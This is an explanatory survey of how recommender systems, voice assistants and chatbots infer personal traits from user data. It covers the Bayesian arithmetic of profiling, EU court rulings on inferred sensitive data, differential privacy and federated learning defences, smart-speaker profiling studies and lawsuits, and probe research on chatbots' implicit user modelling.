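The arithmetic behind such guesses is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. Suppose that 10% of a service's users have some trait, so the odds that a given user has it are 1 to 9. The user's record contains three signals, each twice as common among people with the trait as among everyone else. If the signals are independent, each one doubles the odds:

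1:9 → 2:9 → 4:9 → 8:9

Odds of 8 to 9 are a probability of 8/17, so three unremarkable signals have raised the system's estimate from 10% to about 47%. Ten such signals would raise it above 99%, which is why a long history reveals much more than a short one.

Real signals overlap. If the three signals are high ratings for the three parts of one trilogy, the second and third add little information to the first. If they add nothing, the probability stays at 2/11, or 18%. If, given the first signal, each of the others is 1.2 times as common among people with the trait as among people without it, the probability is about 24%. A system that treats all three as independent would still report 47%, and the error grows with the length of the record.

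How common the trait is matters as much. If only 1% of users have it, the same three independent signals give a probability of about 7.5%. Bhagat and colleagues' basic classifier assumes that both groups are equally common. That does little harm for gender, but for a trait that 10% of users have, it would raise the estimated probability from 47% to 89%. Their paper gives the correction, which requires the company to know how common the trait is. For sexuality or illness, the company may have only a poor estimate, and careless profiling could then mislabel many people.

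Advertisers can accumulate evidence in the same way without seeing anyone's profile. *Attribute Inference from Interactive Targeted Ads* (2026) considers an advertiser who targets ads at chosen categories of people and can see which named users respond. Each response is evidence that the user belongs to the targeted category, and the advertiser can combine this evidence over many campaigns.

### When an inference counts as sensitive data

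The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars companies from processing special category data, such as data revealing political opinions, religious beliefs, health or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. The most relevant exception here is explicit consent. A list of films contains none of this information explicitly, so whether the ban covers it depends on how the law treats inferences.

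In Case C-184/20, decided on 1 August 2022, the EU Court of Justice held that publishing data from which sexual orientation can be indirectly deduced counts as processing special category data. The case did not involve recommender systems. It concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required heads of publicly funded organisations to declare their interests to an ethics commission, which published the declarations online. Each declaration named the person's spouse or partner. A name is ordinary data, but readers can usually deduce the declarant's sexual orientation from it.

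This is close to Nissenbaum's view of inferred pregnancies and faces the same objection, that such restrictions could spread without limit. A partner's name makes the deduction nearly certain, whereas a film rating might raise a probability from 10% to 18%. Later judgments have not set a high threshold for the strength of the evidence. In a 2023 case about Meta (C-252/21), the court held that the ban applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. In 2024 (C-21/23), it held that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data even though the customer may be buying for somebody else. Read broadly, these rulings could bring most long viewing histories under the ban, and a service would then need explicit consent for ordinary recommendations. The court did not say in these judgments how weak the evidence can be before the ban no longer applies.

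The rule also covers only one of the traits that Bhagat and colleagues inferred, because only politics is special category data. Age and gender are ordinary personal data under the GDPR, however the company obtained them.

### Differential privacy

A publisher can protect people by adding random noise. Narayanan and Shmatikov observed that enough noise to disguise whole records would have ruined the Netflix data for the contest, so researchers have mostly turned to adding noise to results computed from the records. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, provides a way to state how much protection the noise gives.

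Take a procedure M that includes some randomness, such as one that computes average ratings and adds noise. M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and for any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Adding, removing or changing one person's data cannot make any result more than e^ε times as likely. With ε = 0.1, that factor is about 1.11, so an observer learns almost nothing about whether a given person took part. A larger ε means less noise and weaker protection.

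Randomised response, a survey technique from the 1960s, shows how this works for one person. Suppose an app wants to know how many of its users have some trait. Each phone reports the true answer with probability 3/4 and the opposite answer with probability 1/4. If p is the true share of users with the trait, the expected share of "yes" reports is

3/4 × p + 1/4 × (1 − p) = 1/4 + p/2

If 30% of the reports are "yes", then p must be about 10%. The company has its statistic. It still knows little about any one person, since a "yes" comes from someone with the trait with probability

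(3/4 × 10%) / 30% = 25%

Someone with the trait is three times as likely to answer "yes" as someone without it, so a "yes" triples the odds that a person has the trait, from 1:9 to 3:9. Here ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1.

The protection makes the results less accurate. With 1,000 users, the estimate of p has a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points, compared with about 0.9 if everyone had answered truthfully. A large company can make up for this with more users, but a small one may not be able to, and the random error would hide a trait that only one user in a thousand has. Repetition also weakens the protection. If the phone answers the same question three times with fresh randomness and reports "yes" each time, the odds rise to 27:9, a probability of 75%. Someone with hundreds of ratings faces the same problem, because the ε values of separate releases add up.

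Where noise is added determines who can see the exact data. In randomised response, the phone adds it, so even the company never receives a reliable answer. Many recommenders with differential privacy instead add noise after the company has collected the ratings. *Privacy-Aware Recommendation with Private-Attribute Protection using Adversarial Learning* (Beigi, Mosallanezhad and colleagues, 2020) describes a method by McSherry and Mironov that adds noise to the statistics used to build a recommender. The company still holds the exact ratings, while outsiders see only the noisy results.

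Such noise does help against outsiders who probe a finished system. *Reference Recommendation based Membership Inference Attack against Hybrid-based Recommender Systems* (2025) develops an attack meant to establish whether a particular person's data helped to train a recommender, which is the kind of inference that differential privacy limits. But a company can still use a model trained with plenty of noise to learn general patterns, such as that women tend to rate a certain film highly, and apply them to any subscriber whose ratings it holds.

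### Training a trait out of the profile

Other defences remove a particular trait from the profiles themselves, which are lists of numbers that a recommender stores for its users. Someone who obtains these profiles can train a program to infer gender or age from them, although neither was in the recommender's training data.

Beigi and colleagues trained a recommender against a simulated attacker that tries to guess private traits from a user's list and the items recommended. The recommender learns to make good recommendations that also cause the attacker to guess wrong. *RAID* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) avoids training two programs against each other, which can be unstable. It first trains normally, then groups users by the trait to be hidden and computes a central pattern that lies between the groups' lists. As it continues to train on recommendations, it pulls each group's lists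 towards that pattern. The pattern has to stay closer to the larger groups, so that fewer users' lists move far, and it must not be too compact, or the lists would also lose information about people's tastes.

The table gives results for hiding gender in MovieLens with one widely used type of recommender. The attacker's accuracy is the average of its accuracy on men and on women, so 50% is no better than guessing. Recommendation quality is the share of users whose top ten recommendations included a film the researchers had held back.

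| Defence | Attacker's accuracy | Held-back film in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 10.6% |
| Noise added to the finished lists | 73% | 1.5% |
| Adjusting the lists after training | 50% | 8.0% |
| Training against a simulated attacker | 52% | 9.8% |
| RAID | 50% | 9.8% |

Across all the datasets and recommenders tested, RAID lowered ranking quality by about 6% on average. Adding noise to finished recommendation lists lowered it by about 59%, and in the example above it ruined the recommendations while barely hindering the attacker. This result does not show how much differential privacy lowers ranking quality in general. On a large set of listening records from the music service Last.fm, with another type of recommender, RAID only reduced the attacker's accuracy at identifying gender from 73% to 64%. In one of the Last.fm tests, training against a simulated attacker raised the real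 attacker's accuracy from 72% to 98%.

These methods protect against an outsider who steals or buys the lists. Beigi and colleagues state that their system does not protect against the recommender, "which is trusted". RAID requires the company to know the gender of the users in its training data, because it cannot make the groups more alike without knowing who is in them. This may be acceptable for gender, but to hide users' sexuality or drug use in the same way, a company would first have to collect that information.

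### Keeping the ratings from the company

Federated learning, which Google researchers introduced in 2016, is meant to train a shared model without collecting everyone's data. For film ratings, each phone could download the films' lists y and use them to calculate its owner's list x, as a set-top box could in the television method. The phone would then work out how the films' lists should change to fit its owner's ratings better, and send the company's server only those changes, not the ratings. The server would average the changes from many phones and send out the improved lists.

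The changes a phone sends can still reveal its owner's ratings. If the phone adjusts only the films its owner has rated, the server can see which films those are, and it may also be able to work out the scores. Suppose the model describes each user with a single number, x, and each film with a single number, y, and predicts a rating by multiplying them. A user with x = 1.5 gives four stars to a film with y = 1 and two stars to a film with y = 2. The model predicts 1.5 and 3, so its errors are 2.5 and −1. The standard update is the error multiplied by x, so the phone sends 3.75 and −1.5. The server knows both updates and both values of y. Only x = 1.5 makes both ratings whole numbers from one to five, so the server can recover the user's profile and both scores.

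Designers can prevent this by having the phones add random masks that cancel out when the server sums all the updates. The server then sees only the total, which is safe as long as enough real users contribute to it. The phones can also add differentially private noise, which reduces accuracy. Without these additions, federated learning protects the ratings from a thief who breaks into the company's database, because they are not stored there, but protects them much less from the company itself.

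*How to Profile Privacy-Conscious Users in Recommender Systems* (Benhamouda and Joye, 2018) goes further by using encryption. The user encrypts their ratings so that the company can do calculations on them without reading them. A second technique, oblivious transfer, lets the user fetch the results for the films they have rated without the company learning which films they are. The company also hides its own data with random numbers that cancel out only in the user's final sum. The user gets their own list x, which they can use to predict their ratings. The company learns only how many films they rated, and dummy entries can disguise even that number.

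With 100 films and ten ratings, the exchange took the user's side under two seconds of computing and the company's side under 1.5 seconds, and required less than 2 MB of data. The company's work grows in proportion to the catalogue, so 3,000 films would take it about 45 seconds on one processor core for each new user. The security proof assumes that both sides follow the protocol, even if they try to learn what they can from the messages. The company also needs other people's ratings to learn the films' lists, although there are encrypted methods for that too. The protocol covers only the ratings. A streaming service has to send the film to the viewer, so it still has a record of what they watched unless it takes separate steps to avoid keeping one.

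## Alexa, Google Assistant and Siri: profiles built from spoken requests

Amazon's Alexa, Google Assistant and Apple's Siri answer spoken requests on phones, smart speakers and other devices, and all three rely on company servers to do it. A spoken request reaches the company as a recording of the speaker's words, their voice and any other sounds in the room, whereas a film rating is only a number and a date.

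### From the wake word to the label

An Echo, Amazon's smart speaker, compares the sounds around it with the acoustic pattern of its wake word, usually "Alexa". According to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, the device stores and sends no audio until it detects that pattern or someone presses its button. A light then comes on and the device streams audio to Amazon's cloud, including a fraction of a second from before the wake word, until Alexa's software estimates that the exchange has ended. Amazon's servers turn the recording into a transcript, identify the request, carry it out and send back a reply.

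Amazon stores the recording, the transcript and a record of what Alexa did, unless the customer has chosen otherwise. It uses these interactions to train its models. Human reviewers check a very small sample and might notice, for example, that Alexa gave the weather for Boston when the customer asked about Austin.

The company may also use requests to sort customers into advertising categories, which researchers call profiling labels. These labels are a kind of inferred attribute. When someone says "Alexa, add dog food to my shopping list", the Echo uploads the sentence, the servers transcribe it, and dog food appears on the list. In the tests described below, accounts used for a series of such commands had an advertising label for pet supplies about eight days later. The command is an implicit signal for the advertising system because the speaker is only trying to fill a shopping list.

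### What the speaker did not mean to give

Sometimes the device mistakes another sound for the wake word and uploads speech that nobody addressed to it, which Amazon calls a false wake. The best figures on how often this happens come from a lawsuit by Alexa users. According to the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the users' evidence suggested one to three false wakes per device per month, and hundreds of millions in total since Alexa's launch. Each device decides about 2.4 million times a month whether to wake, so an error rate of about one in a million produces two or three false wakes. Amazon's staff described false wakes internally as "exceedingly rare", but the company declined to call them "very rare" in public because most people will eventually experience one.

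Some homes have far more false wakes than average. The judge observed that a household might have them every day if someone there is called Alexa or drives a Lexus.

People choose their words when they talk to a machine, but the two or three stray recordings a month can capture them in the middle of an argument or a phone call to a doctor. These recordings may also include guests and children who never agreed to Amazon's terms. Amazon keeps them in the same way as deliberate requests. The account holder can find and delete them in the Alexa app, but a guest usually can't.

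Deliberate requests also reveal personal information. The transcript of "remind me to take my tablets at nine" hints at the speaker's health. The recording might also suggest the speaker's age, where they grew up, whether they sound ill or upset, and whether somebody else is in the room. The FTC treats voice recordings and their transcripts as data derived from biometric sources, meaning measurements of the body. Researchers have shown that software can infer personal traits from the sound of a voice, but the main study of voice profiling did not test whether the assistant companies do this to profile customers.

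### Scripted customers and their labels

*Echoes of Privacy* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,171 experiments with 24,530 queries on Google Assistant, Alexa and Siri, run over 20 months, with the largest batch in summer 2024. The researchers counted each action on an account as an experiment, such as checking a new account for labels or putting a batch of questions to it, so there were fewer than 1,171 test accounts.

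In the main tests, the researchers gave each account a persona, a fictional customer who should be given one particular label, such as "renter" or an interest in toys. They had ChatGPT draft the questions and then edited them. One researcher recorded the questions, and a computer played them to the assistant through ordinary loudspeakers, one a minute. Every account was new and had its own phone number, and the team reset the device to factory settings before each new account logged in. They created ten accounts for each persona and followed them for up to four weeks.

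Because the researchers could not see inside the companies' servers, they relied on privacy laws, such as those of the EU and California, that require companies to show people the data they hold about them. Amazon and Apple supplied files in response to formal access requests, and Google displays its labels on a page called My Ad Center. The table gives the results from summer 2024. Accuracy is the share of accounts that were given the label the script was meant to produce.

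| Assistant and type of request | Labels sought | Accuracy | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Assistant, spoken questions | 15 demographic labels | 16% | 18 days |
| Google, same questions on the web | the same 15 | 29% | 2 days |
| Alexa, general questions | 7 shopping interests | 0% | – |
| Alexa, shopping commands | the same 7 | 100% | 8 days |
| Amazon, shopping on the web | 7 shopping interests | 100% | 7 days |
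| Siri, spoken questions | any label | none found | – |

Google had labelled most accounts before anyone used them. Of 200 new accounts that the researchers left idle for a week, 195 were labelled "homeowner", 195 "not parents", 194 "moderately high income" and 92 "in a relationship". The researchers do not know the source of these labels, but suggest that Google may infer them from a device's internet address. All the test devices shared one address, which would help to explain why the accounts had such similar labels.

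Google corrected some of these guesses after the spoken questions. It changed "homeowner" to "renter" on 80% of the accounts that played renters. It recognised 70% of the married personas, half of those with an advanced degree, 30% of the single ones and 10% of those in a relationship. It labelled none of the other personas correctly. Accounts playing parents of toddlers or teenagers were still labelled "not parents" after four weeks, and those playing people with high or modest incomes kept the label "moderately high income". Accounts playing people who had only finished high school got no education label.

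These results are a poor guide to how well Google knows a real person. The researchers asked ChatGPT for questions that would clearly identify the person asking as, say, single, and few people talk to a smart speaker like that. Real customers also have many interests at once, and in early tests with four labels per persona, the labels became reasonably accurate only after a second round of questions. On the other hand, Google has years of evidence about a long-standing customer from search and other services, but only a few dozen questions from a test account.

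Google's system also changed during the study. In spring 2023, accounts aimed at four of the labels received the correct label 80% of the time, after about five days. By summer 2024, the rate for the same four labels had fallen to at most 25%, and they took about 16 days to appear.

### Voice against web

Google learned faster from questions asked on the web than from the same questions asked by voice. On the seven labels it got right by either route, it was right for 63% of the web accounts and 34% of the voice accounts. (The paper gives 48% for voice, but that average leaves out two labels on which voice scored zero.) The web figures come from only about five accounts per label, so the gap on any single label could be chance. The difference in delay, two days on the web against 18 by voice, is more convincing.

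Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues conclude that people who use Google by voice face a higher privacy risk, because Google mislabels them more often and takes longer to settle on a profile. But someone who doesn't want Google to know about their marriage may prefer voice, because Google usually fails to learn about it that way. The wrong labels still matter if an advertiser or anyone else acts on them.

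Amazon's labels depended entirely on the type of request. Amazon assigned no labels to accounts that asked Alexa for facts about fashion, films or pets, but it assigned the expected label every time to accounts that gave commands, such as adding a product to a shopping list. Those labels take little inference, because putting toys on a list already shows an interest in toys.

Apple's files contained no labels before or after the researchers asked questions through the Siri accounts. Siri passes some general questions to outside search engines, so the researchers also linked new Google accounts to the phone to check whether Google was doing the profiling instead. They found no sign of this after four weeks. Apple's privacy policy does allow the company to infer interests for advertising, so this result from 2023 and 2024 may not hold in later years.

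For all three companies, the labels that the researchers found are a minimum, because they saw only what the companies disclosed. A profile stored as a list of numbers, like those that recommender systems keep, might never appear as a readable label in the response to an access request. Because of the delays, a customer who asks for their data a few days after buying a smart speaker may receive an empty file and wrongly conclude that the company does not profile them.

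### Opting out

Google gives customers the most detailed control. They can correct a label, turn off a single category such as education, or turn off personalised advertising altogether. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues turned off personalised advertising for accounts with established labels, waited a week and turned it on again. Every demographic category then showed "not enough info", and still did four weeks later.

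Amazon customers can opt out of interest-based advertising entirely, but they cannot correct individual wrong labels. After the researchers opted out and had Amazon delete the personal information in its advertising systems, they saw only generic advertisements. Customers can also declare their own interests, but Amazon adds these to the inferred ones without removing any. Apple also has a switch for personalised advertising, but the researchers could not test it because there were no labels to remove.

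In these tests, the opt-outs worked as the companies described, but they apply to advertising labels. Separate settings control recordings and transcripts.

The researchers tested the assistants before chatbot versions replaced them. In particular, their finding that general questions to Alexa resulted in no label may not hold for the chatbot version, which invites long conversations. Amazon's privacy notice already allowed more profiling than the researchers observed, so Amazon could extend its profiling without changing its terms.

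### The end of "Do Not Send Voice Recordings"

Until 2025, a few Echo owners could keep their recordings out of the cloud by turning on "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", a setting that made the device process the audio itself. It was available only on the Echo Show 10, the Echo Show 15 and the fourth-generation Echo Dot, and only to owners in the United States who used the device in English. SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out* reported that Amazon would withdraw the setting on 28 March 2025. In an email to the customers who used it, Amazon explained that it was adding generative AI features to Alexa that rely on cloud processing. It also said that fewer than 0.03% of customers used the setting.

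Amazon moved these customers to another option, "Don't save recordings". Their speech now goes to the cloud, where Amazon deletes the audio after handling the request. They lose voice ID, the feature that recognises who in the household is speaking and personalises the reply (Jackson, 2025, *Do You Hear What I Hear?*). Amazon builds a voice ID from stored recordings, so it cannot offer the feature without them.

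Even when a customer chooses "Don't save recordings", Amazon keeps transcripts for 30 days after the last request in a conversation, partly to improve its services, unless the customer deletes them sooner. A transcript is nearly as useful as a recording for working out what someone wants to buy, so the option protects the sound of a person's voice and home much better than it protects what they said.

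There is a reasonable case for Amazon's decision. Umar Iqbal, a computer scientist who has studied how Amazon infers advertising interests from smart speakers, told the news service of Washington University in St. Louis that the devices lack the power to run large AI models. Maintaining a second way of processing speech for very few people would presumably also add costs, and Amazon's devices division has lost a great deal of money.

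The 0.03% is weak support because most customers owned devices without the setting, and nobody knows how many of them would have used it. The new features also did not require Amazon to remove the setting. Someone who uses an Echo to set kitchen timers gains little from generative AI, and Amazon could have kept local processing for people who did not want the new Alexa. Jackson notes that security-conscious owners may have bought models with the setting because they seemed to suit their needs.

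Iqbal's main complaint is that customers cannot see how a company processes their recordings or when it deletes them. He pointed to Apple, which is more selective about what it sends to the cloud and has designed servers intended to keep requests unreadable even to the company.

Jackson also took Amazon's email as a sign that the company was collecting more voice data to train its AI. Amazon does train on customers' interactions, but in the email it gave processing as the reason for the change. If it deletes the audio as promised, it will have few recordings to train on from the customers it moved to "Don't save recordings", though it may still have their transcripts.

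### Alexa+ in 2026

Amazon unveiled Alexa+, the version of Alexa built on large language models, a few weeks before it withdrew the setting. By October 2026, Alexa+ was free to all Prime members and available on Echo devices, tablets, the Alexa app and the web (Hively, 2026, *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*). It can draw on a customer's emails, calendar and home cameras as well as their requests.

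Joining Alexa+ turns on Follow Up Mode on compatible devices, which lets people make further requests without repeating the wake word. A light shows when the device is recording. This makes conversation easier but removes the check that the wake word provides. After asking for a recipe, someone might tell their partner that they can't afford the ingredients, and the device could upload that remark too.

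Customers can delete recordings, transcripts and typed requests at any time, or have Amazon delete them automatically after 3 or 18 months. While Amazon is processing a deletion request, it may still use the data to personalise replies. Deletion does not clear the profile, because Amazon may keep records of what Alexa did and which products the customer searched for, along with files they shared and preferences they mentioned, to keep personalising Alexa's replies. This retained information resembles the memory of chatbots such as ChatGPT.

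If a customer taps the thumbs-down button to complain about an answer, Amazon keeps a copy of the transcript, even if the customer later deletes the conversation. Amazon may also continue to use a model that it trained on someone's requests before they deleted them.

### Penalties, settlements and lawsuits

In the main US government case against Alexa, Amazon agreed in 2023 to pay a $25 million civil penalty over recordings of children, according to the US Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*. The government alleged that Amazon had kept children's recordings indefinitely by default and had sometimes failed to delete data when parents asked. More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles. The FTC added that Amazon had deleted files in some databases while keeping transcripts elsewhere, and that for at least a year it had let 30,000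 employees listen to users' recordings, though many had no need to.

The settlement requires Amazon to delete child profiles that nobody has used for 18 months, unless a parent asks to keep them. After a customer asks Amazon to delete voice data, the company may not use that data to create or improve products. This does not seem to require Amazon to discard models it trained earlier, an exception it now describes to customers.

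Apple and Google have settled with customers over accidental recordings. Bloomberg Law's *Apple's $95 Million Deal Over Siri Recordings Gets Final Nod* (2025) reported that a judge approved Apple's settlement on 4 September 2025. The customers alleged that Siri had activated by accident and recorded private conversations, and that third parties had received the recordings and used them for advertising. Apple denied this. Claimants received about $8 for each device, according to CBS News' *Got a bank deposit from "Lopez Voice Assistant"?*. Apple also agreed to delete individual Siri recordings from before October 2019, according to *$95M Apple Siri Settlement, Approved by Court, Resolves Class Action Lawsuit* (2025).

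A judge gave final approval to Google's $68 million settlement on 13 October 2026. It covers people in the United States who bought Google's devices, or whose speech Google Assistant recorded without the wake phrase or disclosed to outside reviewers, between May 2016 and March 2026. Google denies wrongdoing. *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval* (Rijo, 2026) reports about 1.49 million claims, with buyers likely to receive $18 to $56 each and other people Google recorded $2 to $10. The lawyers receive about $22.7 million.

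The buyers get more partly because their legal position was stronger. In 2022 the judge let them sue as a group over broken promises but refused to let people who had been recorded by accident sue as a group. This left the people whose privacy was most directly at stake with less bargaining power in the negotiations.

Alexa users are still suing Amazon. Varona's *Amazon Alexa Users Win Cert. Of 1.2M-Member BIPA Class* (2025) reported that a judge in Illinois has allowed about 1.2 million of them to sue together over voiceprints that Amazon allegedly made of them. In the Washington case that produced the figures on false wakes, the judge rejected the users' consumer protection claims on 31 March 2026. People who live with an Alexa device that someone else registered can still pursue wiretapping claims over false wakes, according to MLex's *Amazon fails to fully avoid US wiretapping case over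 Alexa recordings* (2026). Law360's *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al* reported that the users asked the judge in April to revive the consumer claims and that Amazon opposed the request in May.

The judge found no deception where Amazon's terms and help pages disclosed a practice, such as the existence of false wakes, whether or not customers had read them. Where he assumed that the disclosures were misleading, for example about how Amazon had used false wakes before 2019, the claim failed because the users had no evidence of having read them.

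The judge relied on an earlier case about profiling. In 2023, a court in the same district dismissed a consumer protection claim over Amazon's use of Alexa voice data for advertising because the company's policies did not conceal the practice. An appeals court upheld the decision in 2024. On that reasoning, Washington's consumer protection law does little to stop a company from inferring customers' interests from their spoken requests if it has disclosed somewhere that it may do so.

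## What chatbots infer about a user from a conversation

People tell a chatbot far more than they tell a smart speaker. When they ask it to edit a cover letter, explain a blood test or word a difficult message, they mention personal details with little thought.

The sick-leave email imagined by Monteiro and colleagues shows how much a model can infer from a few such facts. The woman mentions that she woke up with a fever again and can still send a client handoff that evening. The word "again" suggests a recurring illness, the handoff suggests a job serving clients, and the note to a manager suggests that she is not in charge. Her offer to work with a fever hints that she feels under pressure. The researchers' software recorded the fever and the handoff as facts, and inferred from them, with 78% confidence, that she may feel work pressure while sick.

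Language models can infer personal attributes from a conversation because developers train them largely to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. People of different ages, places and occupations write about different things in different ways, so a model has to learn which kinds of people tend to use which phrases to predict well. Models can infer a personal attribute from each of the comments below, which come from a synthetic dataset that *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) used to test what people notice. ("PII" stands for personally identifiable information, such as names and phone numbers.)

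| Comment | Inferred attribute | Probable clue |
|---|---|---|
| "Still make shakshuka like mom taught - taste of home." | Born in Jerusalem | A childhood dish, and a home that is now elsewhere |
| "Even eating out feels like luxury now." | Middle income | "Now" implies that meals out used to be affordable |
| "Kite tech's fascinating though - lighter materials would've been game-changers back then!" | Aged 50 | "Back then" implies memories of older kites |
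| "Finally mastered sorting laundry correctly!" | Single | A stereotype about who does the laundry |

Some of these inferences are less certain than others. People eat shakshuka across North Africa and the Middle East, so the exact city is partly a guess, and being bad at laundry is weak evidence about whether someone is married.

A chatbot can infer details about a user even if the company stores nothing. The app sends the model the whole conversation so far with each new message, and the model processes all of it to write a reply. Turning off ChatGPT's memory stops details from carrying over to later conversations, but the model still responds to clues about the user in the current one.

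### How much one conversation gives away

Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, tested how much of a person's profile a model could recover from a single chat. They took 240 profiles from a US health survey and had Claude play each person, with instructions to keep personal details private by default. GPT-5.4 played the chatbot without seeing the profiles, then read each finished conversation and tried to infer 21 attributes, such as age, occupation and history of counselling.

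The model guessed an average of about nine attributes per conversation, and its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, so it correctly inferred about a third of the profile. Long conversations revealed only slightly more than short ones. In the worst case, the guesses described a 43-year-old female medical practitioner who lived with her child, had anxiety and depression, and had received counselling in the past year.

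These figures include details that the simulated users stated outright. The researchers also compared the chats with transcripts of real counselling sessions. Both contained almost the same number of attributes in total, but the simulated users revealed mental health conditions far more often than real clients did, and their age and sex much less often. The study therefore probably overstates what real users would reveal about their health and understates the rest.

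Real conversations with chatbots can reveal much less about a user. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used conversations from people in 75 countries who had also described themselves to the researchers. They asked Kimi K2.6, a strong open model, to choose one option for each of seven personal attributes. The model did better than always guessing the largest group only for gender and English proficiency. For ethnicity it scored 68.4 out of 100, compared with 73.2 for always guessing the largest group.

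Differences between the two tests explain much of the gap. GPT-5.4 could skip an attribute when it found no evidence, whereas Kimi had to guess every time. Many of the real conversations were about political controversies or values, and a discussion of an election may reveal little about someone's marriage, while a request for help with depression is directly about the user. The risk therefore depends heavily on what a person uses the chatbot for.

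### Probes

A model can also adapt its replies to an inferred attribute that it never mentions. To detect this, researchers look inside the model. A language model passes text through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, for every word. A probe is a small separate program that reads one of these lists and guesses a fact about the user. For each possible answer, a linear probe multiplies every activation in the list h by a learned weight in the list w, adds up the products and adds a constant b:

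score = w·h + b

The probe predicts the answer with the highest score. Researchers set the probe's weights using conversations for which they know the correct answer. If the probe then predicts well on new conversations, the activations contain the information. This does not show that the information affects the model's replies, which researchers have to test separately.

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, applied probes to three small open models. They generated 14,000 conversations from templates, which let them control everything the simulated user said. After an introduction, the user asks for advice six times about a food, a drink, a hobby or a personality trait. Some introductions state the user's age, gender, race or socio-economic status, and others state none of these. The items are either neutral, such as bread, or stereotypical of one group,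 such as miso soup for Asian people.

The researchers trained the probes only on introductions in which the user openly stated an identity, then applied them to conversations in which the user had not stated one. When the items were stereotypically Asian, the probe for Google's Gemma 2 classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% when the items were neutral. For Meta's Llama 3.1, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%.

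The models' direct answers gave almost no sign of this. When the simulated user asked questions such as "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. Indirect requests were more revealing. After a stereotypically Asian conversation, the researchers asked Llama for a story about the user attending a festival from their own culture, and it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

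Stating an identity at the start reduced the effect but did not always remove it. Even after users stated their identity, Gemma's probe guessed the stereotyped group in 56% to 74% of conversations with non-binary users, white users, and users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, and the stated group in only 24% to 39%. The probes for all three models made errors on gender, and Llama's assigned the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time.

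The researchers could correct this by adding a multiple of the probe's weights for the stated group to the model's activations. This worked well, pushing the model back towards what the user had said. When the user had not stated a group, they tried pushing the model towards "no information", but its replies to indirect requests then mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

Real users do not put a stereotype into every message, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often the problem arises in practice. The probes can also be inaccurate. In neutral conversations, the probes for Llama and Gemma drifted towards guessing that the user was a child.

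### Suppressing the signal

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested whether such internal signals change what a model recommends. They wrote pairs of conversations that were identical except that one contained cues such as a Kwanzaa celebration or the slang phrase "no cap", and ended each conversation by asking for five films. They measured the cues' internal effect by subtracting the model's activations for the neutral conversation from those for the one with cues. The correlation between the size of this difference and how much the film list changed was as high as 0.87 in the strongest cases, but weak where the cues barely changed the list.

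To suppress the signal, the researchers averaged these differences into a single direction v, scaled to length 1, and subtracted the part of the activations h that lies along it:

h′ = h − α(v·h)v

With α = 1, this removes that part exactly, and larger values overshoot. If h is (3, 2) and v is (1, 0), then α = 1 gives (0, 2), but α = 5 gives (−12, 2), which points the opposite way along v.

The obvious alternative to the internal edit is to tell the model to ignore demographics. With α = 5, the edit moved Qwen3-8B's film lists away from the cue's influence up to 9.2 times as far as the instruction did. On Mistral-7B, the instruction sometimes moved the lists towards the cue. The edit lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by at most 2.8 percentage points. However, α = 5 overshoots, so part of the edit's advantage may come from pushing the model the other way, not just from removing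 the signal.

Edits did not reliably reduce the influence of one attribute without affecting another. In 18 tests, the conversation contained two kinds of cue, such as race and gender. The share of films associated with the targeted attribute fell significantly in seven tests, and the share associated with the other attribute stayed unchanged in only three of those. On Qwen3-8B, an edit in conversations with cues to both race and age cut the share of race-associated films by 13 percentage points and the share of age-associated films by 10.

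This is weak privacy protection. Yan and colleagues did not test whether a probe could still detect the user's race after the edit, so the information may remain in the activations without affecting the film list. The edit also requires access to the model's internals, so a ChatGPT user can only type the instruction.

### When the topic does the work

A chatbot can treat groups differently without inferring who belongs to them. A mention of Kwanzaa may change its film recommendations because Kwanzaa has become a topic of the conversation, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot rule out this explanation. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that different cues to the same group, such as names and dialect, change a model's behaviour in different ways, so an apparent effect of race may be a response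 to one particular cue.

Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues tested what chatbots infer about users by adding questions about salaries, benefits, law, medicine and politics to the end of real conversations. Where the recommended salaries differed significantly between groups of users, the gap between the highest and lowest groups averaged $360. The gap between individual conversations could reach $20,000. The topic of the conversation was the best predictor of the recommended salary. People who had discussed luxury travel received higher figures, and people who had mentioned a tight budget or a job search received lower ones.

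Younger people talk about job searches more often, which helps explain why they received slightly lower figures on average. This can happen without the model inferring anyone's age. In such cases there is no inferred attribute for the user to inspect, correct or delete.

### What users notice

Wang, Taft and colleagues asked 240 people in the United States to read comments like those in the table above. For each comment, participants rated how likely it was that a model could infer each of eight attributes, only one of which the comment revealed. Random answers would have identified that attribute 40% of the time, because two of the five options on the scale counted as a yes. Participants identified it 48% of the time. They did best on location, at 67%, and worst on occupation, at 21%.

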